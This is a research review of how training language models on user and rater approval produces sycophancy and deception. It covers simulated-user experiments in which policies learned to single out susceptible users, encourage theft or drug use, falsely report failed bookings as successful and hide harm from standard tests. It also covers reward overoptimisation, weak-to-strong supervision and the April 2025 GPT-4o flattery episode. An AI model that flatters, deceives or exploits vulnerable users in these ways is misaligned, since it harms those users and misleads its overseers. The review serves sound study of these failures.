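Users often rate a reply before its consequences appear, and they share any misconceptions in their own prompts. Annotators can have the same problems, and the two groups are not clearly distinct. For some datasets, including part of Anthropic's, annotators held their own conversations with the model, and those conversations could reveal things about the annotators.

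### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a policy would learn to single out susceptible users. (Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of the annotator experiment, which accepts that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.) They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

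| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing about an error | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

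The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, Williams and colleagues took the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, trained the policy on both, and generated new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained policy called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection.

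In the first experiments by Williams and colleagues, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. They then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, with backgrounds that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice.

The word "gullible" might have made susceptible users too easy to identify, so other experiments used less obvious cues, in populations where half the users were susceptible. In one, the only cue was the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to treat users who liked red differently from users who liked blue. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the policy could only tell them apart later in the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and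 20% of conversations with the rest. When a policy is uncertain which kind of user it is talking to, it can also harm users who never rewarded harmful behaviour.

Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but not always. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

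The damage was also hard to detect. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data improved policies' scores on these tests without removing the problem. Tests without susceptible users don't trigger the bad behavior, so a developer would have to inspect conversations like those used in training to find it.

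Williams and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour also increased in these models. But all the users were simulated, and some situations were artificial, with the booking tool always failing and risky choices always turning out well in the short term. The simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas most real conversations receive no rating.

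These experiments show that a policy can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users who consistently reward harmful replies. They do not measure how many real users would reward such replies, or how consistently, and a real person with a gambling problem might well prefer honest advice.

### Later experiments on user approval

Later researchers have mostly used the second design, training models on the approval of users or audiences. Their models have 7 to 70 billion parameters and are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. None of these researchers repeated the human test of false positives.

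Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, provide the most useful comparison with the missing-stories experiment, because their assistant sometimes knew the truth. It helped customers look for products with a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the matter open. The customer could see only the price. These are the rates at which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction:

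| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Missing information cannot explain the last row. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had weakened the link between these beliefs and the model's claims much more than it had confused the model about the facts. However, training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which created an unusually strong incentive to give false good news, and a rater who could check the product would have rewarded different answers.

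The effects were smaller in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, politician or news story, each model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned to imitate the winner. Selecting the preferred one of two messages is mild optimisation pressure compared with the levels at which the theory predicts strong amplification.

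Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, mostly from a low level. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where false information rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the tenth comparison, false information in the other model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and these raters preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Training had raised that model's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches only from 2.3% to 2.6%. That increase is too small to account for much of the gain, so most of what the model learned about selling was probably legitimate, or at least not false.

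In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot. They added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and used the total to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then compared three versions in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

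A small weight on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand had received a heart, so the larger increase amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Han and colleagues noticed that the model's tone became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, it also began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye.

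Han and colleagues identified at least one bias in the heart reward. Users rarely reward a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That reward came from expert annotators, so annotator feedback was correcting an error in user feedback. They did not report whether factual accuracy changed or whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, though the simulated experiments suggest measuring both.

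## Measurements across model sizes and capabilities

A more capable policy makes fewer mistakes, and it may work out what raters meant even where their ratings are wrong. It can also predict raters more accurately and write wrong answers that are harder to catch. The share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted is the error rate multiplied by the false positive rate, so making fewer mistakes lowers this share, while making them harder to catch raises it.

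Raters can accept fewer errors overall even as each error becomes harder to catch. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, cannot exceed 100%, so a large enough fall in errors always reduces the number accepted. But where raters prefer the wrong answer, training rewards errors, so more capable models will not necessarily make fewer of them.

Most measurements across model sizes address only part of this question. The most common one measures how often a model gives in to a user's opinion.

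### Early results on sycophancy and size

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. RLHF did not reduce this tendency.

Wei, Huang and colleagues extended the test to Google's PaLM models in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). A user stated a view on politics, philosophy or research on language processing, then asked for the model's. Scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8%, and scaling to 540 billion increased it by another 10%. Instruction tuning had a larger effect, raising agreement by 26% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

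Neither PaLM nor its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, had been through RLHF, so raters' errors did not cause the trend in their results. The PaLM results therefore cannot show that RLHF scales badly, though people often cite these results as evidence that it does. Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for the trend, but suggested that larger models might be better at identifying which option matched the user's opinion. The questions also had no correct answers, so agreeing with the user was not necessarily a mistake.

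One test of Flan-PaLM models used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When asked about a sum on its own, every model except the smallest rejected it nearly every time. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch and agree too, even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly.

Other early evidence conflicted with this. Yao and colleagues report that the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Their own experiments suggest that part of the disagreement arises because "sycophancy" refers to two behaviours: deferring to a claim in the prompt and abandoning an answer when the user objects. Pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.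 They mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure?", whereas every post-trained model gave up its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Perez and Wei had measured the first behaviour, so their trends with size provide little evidence about how models respond to an objection.

### Newer models and factual questions

Larger models were harder to mislead in most of the recent tests that used questions with known answers. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models abandoned correct answers less often. Every model was still less accurate after a user offered a wrong opinion, and larger models tended to become more confident even when they gave up a correct answer.

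The effect of model size on sycophancy varies by model family. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that sycophancy clearly declined across Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In Llama 3, the 1-billion-parameter model was extremely sycophantic, and the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters remained more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size. The study also corrected for models changing their answers erratically, a correction that mattered most below 8 billion parameters. Without it, some of the increase in consistency would be mistaken for greater resistance to users.

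A falling rate of changed answers can mislead for another reason. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, the log-odds by which it favours its own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can change to the suggested one only if

$$\text{push} \geq \text{lead}$$

A model with a lead of 2 favours its answer by about 7 to 1, and a user's claim that pushes against that answer by 3 overturns it. A model with a lead of 5 keeps its answer under the same push, although the claim has influenced it just as much. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. A larger lead also makes it harder for users to correct wrong answers.

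Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Yao and colleagues also tested Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. A pretrained model's lead grew little with size, and the pattern in the push held at every size. This suggests that some of the resistance in large released models comes from how developers post-trained them. The models gave multiple-choice answers without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

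*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found the opposite pattern on 100 hard arithmetic problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1, a frontier model from late 2025, followed the hint 8 times, while the much older GPT-3.5 never did. But GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints on 24 to 32% of easier problems, so its perfect record on the hard ones probably did not reflect good judgement.

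*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports the same pattern and attributes it to the considerable ability a model needs to justify a wrong hint. Its analysis of the eight failures fits that explanation poorly. GPT-5.1 usually worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its answer anyway, which looks more like compliance than rationalisation. GPT-5.1 also solved 76% of the hard problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5, so a user would still do better with the newer model.

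*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, concludes that trends with scale depend on the setting, and lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounds. Researchers need to vary size and training independently to separate these effects from capability.

### Separating capability from deliberate training

Wei and colleagues showed how much a small amount of deliberate training can do. They turned examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims and added a fictional user who agreed or disagreed at random. The correct response depended only on whether the claim was true. Training the Flan-PaLM models on these examples for 1,000 steps took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

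After this training, the models matched users' views on the opinion questions 4.7 to 10% less often. All but the smallest model also rejected nearly every false sum, whether or not the user agreed with it. The training data contained no mathematics, so the models had learned something more general than the correct answers to sums.

Greater capability did not remove sycophancy by itself, but it made the correction possible. An example cannot teach a model to prefer the truth over the user's opinion if the model cannot tell which claims are true, so Wei and colleagues removed claims that a model could not judge correctly when the user's opinion was left out. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the sums with this filter but behaved unpredictably without it. The 8-billion-parameter model ended up agreeing with every false sum, with or without the filter.

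The correction also needed labels that did not come from raters' opinions of the responses. A low sycophancy score after training on such labels shows that the training worked, not that sycophancy disappears as models grow.

Reward models allow a cleaner comparison. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested several at or near the top of a public ranking. For each reward model, they found questions on which it scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion and checked whether the model favoured that suggestion. The table leaves out one older model. Both Skywork-Qwen models came from the same training process.

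| Reward model | Parameters | Sides with user who is wrong | Sides with user who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen | 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen | 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama | 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama | 8 billion | 58.3% | 99.6% |

Making the Skywork-Qwen model about 13 times larger reduced harmful agreement by 19 percentage points and increased appropriate agreement by 12. This is the best evidence here that capability itself helps. But the two Llama models, which share a size and family, differ by 27 points in harmful agreement, so training choices can matter more than a large increase in size. The comparison is approximate because each model was tested only on questions it could answer.

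Skywork-Llama led the public ranking at the time but sided with mistaken users more often than the Qwen model of the same size. Capable general-purpose models are not reliably better judges either. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly favoured sycophantic responses, while reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters favoured them about as often as people did.

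Fein and colleagues also tried to remove biases inside the reward models. For each bias, they took the average difference in internal activity between responses with and without the relevant feature, then subtracted activity in that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced biases about length and expressed uncertainty. It failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

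Correcting a preference for long answers can go too far. Several newer reward models were trained on data that developers had curated to remove this preference, and they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

### How reward-model size and policy size affect overoptimisation

Public reward models have at least two kinds of error, those learned from raters and those introduced in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolate the second kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and measured how the gold score changed.

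The learned reward kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then usually fell. This is overoptimisation, and it followed simple curves. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain gives way to a loss. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *N* = 60,000.

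Larger reward models had a smaller β. For best-of-*N* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If a larger reward model halves β and leaves α unchanged, the maximum gain doubles and the peak comes at four times the KL divergence. A peak at best-of-19 would move to about best-of-8,100, so the developer could optimize much further before the gold score fell.

Gao and colleagues explain the curves by two kinds of error. Random errors in the reward model make optimisation less effective, because it favours responses with lucky scores as well as good ones. Under simple assumptions about the noise, these errors slow the gain but never reverse it. The decline probably happens because optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and its scores for these responses stop tracking the gold model's.

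Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same reward model, and found surprisingly little difference in how much they exploited its errors. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned reward and gold score was nearly the same. Results were similar with a second reward model 250 times larger. The policies covered only a fivefold range of sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating because none was capable enough to manipulate a reward model actively.

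A KL penalty also worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model stands for both human approval and true quality. The two therefore cannot differ, so the experiment does not measure human bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their experiment leaves out. With biased human raters, a larger reward model would let the developer push approval higher before it peaked. On questions where approval and quality conflict, that would reduce quality further.

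More comparisons have a similar effect, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in gold score is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of gold scores, *K* the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons and *p* the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1 and the policy can move as far as it likes, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

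In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold scores followed the predicted curve closely, including when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels. The probability of a label changing depended on how close the two gold scores were. They did not test labels with a consistent bias, so their curve describes how quickly more ratings improve approval.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

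The most direct test of whether a capable model can do better than its supervisor comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People may one day have to supervise models that know much more than they do. The researchers, all at OpenAI, studied an analogous case by having small models supervise large ones:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then used it to label new examples. Its labels contained mistakes.
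2. They trained a large pretrained model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, as a ceiling.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the large model had recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

In one image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points separating the supervisor from the ceiling model, or about 42%.

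The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Larger share |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40% | Smaller share |
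| Predicting human preferences | Usually about 10%, rarely over 20% | Little improvement |

Results were weakest for reward modelling, the RLHF task of predicting human preferences. The experiment treated the human comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT as correct, so it shows how poorly a strong model recovers human preferences from a weak model's predictions of them. It does not test whether a model can avoid learning the human raters' own errors. Burns and colleagues also did not optimise a policy against the resulting reward models, which would have tested the remaining errors more severely.

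"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports several ways to recover more of the performance gap. On the language benchmarks, one method added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps only when the student's judgement is better than the supervisor's. For preferences, the student was first trained to predict the text of the responses without seeing which ones people preferred. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this recovered 30 to 40% of the gap. However, finding that moment required the correct labels, so a developer without them could not do the same.

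### Why consistent errors are the hard case

A student model that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly will reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and the usual loss function does not prevent this when data is unlimited. The student models in Burns et al. did better because they trained briefly on limited data. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to learn the supervisor's errors.

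The kind of errors mattered as much as their number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave students two sets of labels with the same accuracy. Students trained on labels with random errors became much more accurate than the labels. The other labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its predictions exactly. Students trained on these labels barely improved on the supervisor. Students learned errors that followed a simple rule, such as mislabelling the longest prompts, faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

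In the most extreme test, every prompt included an added sentence in which a speaker gave the supervisor's label as an opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to about 5% with it. The student had in effect learned to be sycophantic, although the large model was capable of answering many of the questions correctly.

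One finding is that larger student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying. If this also held for human raters, more capable models would be less likely to learn the raters' errors.

Burns and colleagues doubt that their results will carry over to human raters. Their student models had no special reason to be good at predicting the mistakes of the small language models that supervised them, but a model pretrained on human writing has seen many examples of human mistakes. Raters' preferences for confident wording, agreement and neat formatting may be especially easy to learn. The experiments therefore probably make the problem look easier than it is.

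Theoretical results are similar. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It also warns against training the student for too long. Under certain assumptions, it proves that the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. This result depends heavily on those assumptions, since a student can also disagree with its teacher because the student is wrong.

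### Persuasion

A model that knows the right answer may still be able to earn a higher rating by arguing for a wrong one. Raters' ability to resist this depends partly on how persuasive the model is.

A persuasive model can argue well for correct answers, so persuasiveness is not harmful in itself. But evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more wrong answers from a trained policy with only about 7 billion parameters, and a much stronger model may have more ways to convince them. Repeating that test across a wide range of model sizes would show directly whether the false positive rate rises with capability, but researchers have not yet done this.

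### Checkable rewards and what they leave to people

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. These rewards don't use preference labels, so raters' errors can't enter that way. Shapira and colleagues note that a checkable reward that favours bad answers has a misspecified check, which can be fixed, whereas a reward learned from preferences may favour bad answers because it accurately reflects the raters' preferences.

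Progress on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that RLHF copes with biased raters. A model can become far better at mathematics while the people who rate its advice make the same mistakes as before. The improvement may carry over to advice, since a model that reasons well can detect more of its own errors. Whether it reports them to the user depends on what the rest of its training rewards. GPT-5.1, for example, solved a problem correctly but gave the wrong hint as its answer.

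Checks can also be incomplete, like the two-test reward in the programming experiment, and a valid proof may establish a different statement from the one the user intended. People still have to decide what to test and whether the result is what they wanted.

Raters also have to judge work that nobody can check well automatically, such as medical advice, a summary of conflicting evidence or a reply to someone in distress. As programs take over checking other tasks, these make up a growing share of raters' work. In these tasks, raters can easily mistake confident wording and agreement for quality, and they may never learn that an answer was wrong. If models keep improving through checkable rewards while raters stay the same, the gap between them will widen, so it is important to know how well human judges can oversee models that know more than they do.

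## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Most experiments on flawed ratings use small models or simulated users. Commercial chatbots are large and have real users, but companies train them on several signals at once and publish few details. It is therefore easier to establish that a problem occurs in these chatbots than to identify its cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained of absurd flattery. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by the chatbot that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing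 instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

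OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but a hypothetical example shows how small changes could add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than a candid one, and the user-feedback reward scores it 2 points higher.

| Share of weight on user feedback | Lead for flattery (points) | Flattery at a pressure of 10, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.4 | 0.5% |
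| 30% | −0.1 | 8% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 65% |

If two changes each added 10 percentage points to the weight on user feedback, each would look tolerable when tested alone, but together they would make flattery the usual response.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new model's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

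Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

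User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the model. If users tend to reward flattery, an A/B test that measures their approval will share the bias it is meant to detect. The expert testers were a more independent check, but their evidence was only an impression, while the A/B test produced quantitative results.

Users' reactions varied, and many complained within two days. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies, which would fit OpenAI's remark that it had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained may also have differed from those who clicked thumbs up.

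After the rollback, OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might penalise flattery that people tire of, but the effect depends on how satisfaction is measured, because the April update had also done well on how many users returned daily.

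### How far ratings explain the episode

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They could see the reward signals and training runs, so their judgement is worth more than an outsider's guess. But restoring the old version reversed every change at once, so the improvement that followed cannot show which change had caused the problem. A better test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs reward and compare both versions on the same prompts. OpenAI reported no such test in either account.

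The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, included it when he said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. A reward added in April cannot have caused the sycophancy in that version. OpenAI's first account described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training, so users' ratings may have contributed in March as well, but so may any other part of the training process.

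Commercial decisions, like ratings, can make chatbots more agreeable. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message was linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people and reported protests about its colder successor. A company that wants to keep such users has a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable even if it never trains on their ratings.

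### Users' preference for flattering advice

OpenAI's user data are private, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested users' preferences directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position.

| What the user described | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
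|---|---|---|
| A situation in which they wanted advice | 39% | About 87% |
| A dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| A harmful action, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since they give their results as gaps from the human rate. On the advice questions, the models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

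Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The median model took an explicit position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, although Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the paper, found the same pattern when they counted the other replies. On the Reddit disputes, each model had to choose between two verdicts. A model that guessed would have sided with the user about half the time, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. Separating the two would require knowing how often the same models blamed people whom Reddit users had cleared.

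The preprint also dates its GPT-4o version to November 2024, before the updates that Altman criticised. Frequent endorsement was therefore not limited to the April update or to OpenAI. Many companies may have trained on ratings with the same bias, but the similar text that the models learned from before any ratings were used could also explain the pattern.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the person, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were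 after a supportive reply, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Question | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you try to repair things? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the response? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would you use this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

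Participants' judgement of the dispute did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between replies they were told came from a person and those they were told came from an AI system. However, they rated replies more highly when they thought a person had written them.

The preference for supportive replies was modest. In the real conflicts, the gap of 0.46 points and its margin of error imply about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant who got support would rate the response higher than one who got criticism would. If a reward model learned that preference and nothing opposed it, a pressure of 10 would still raise the share of supportive replies from 20% to about 90%.

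Whether this preference is an error depends on who was right. In the imagined disputes, participants rated the supportive reply higher even though it contradicted the verdict of Reddit users. If that verdict was correct, participants made a systematic error. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, so the model may sometimes have criticised people unfairly.

The critical replies were also harsh: GPT-4o was instructed to call the participant's behaviour unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whereas a good adviser might have disagreed tactfully. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer support to condemnation, but not that they prefer it to the best available correction.

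Asking users whether a reply was fair might not reveal the problem. Participants who received supportive replies called the model objective or unbiased about as often as those who received criticism.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. Their experiments support one step in that argument, that people rate flattering advice more highly. They did not train a model on those ratings, so the cause of the endorsement they measured in commercial models remains open.

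### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Public leaderboards also let users' preferences influence chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. A high rank is good publicity, so a company has a reason to please voters even if it doesn't train on their votes.

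When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick (Willison, 2025). That version ranked second. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

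Meta had also tested many candidates. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release. Publishing only the best score is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and it can reward luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

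They also fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of examples from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. The model may have learned voters' biases, or it may have got better at the kinds of question that Arena users ask.

### Rankings that control for style

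Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimate how much of a model's score comes from the form of its answers. They add style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\cdot z\big)$$

Here β is each model's strength after the adjustment, *z* lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly each difference predicts votes. For length, *z* is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so it is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

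When Chatbot Arena first adjusted its rankings for response style in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially. Of the style features included in the adjustment, length had by far the greatest influence on raters' votes.

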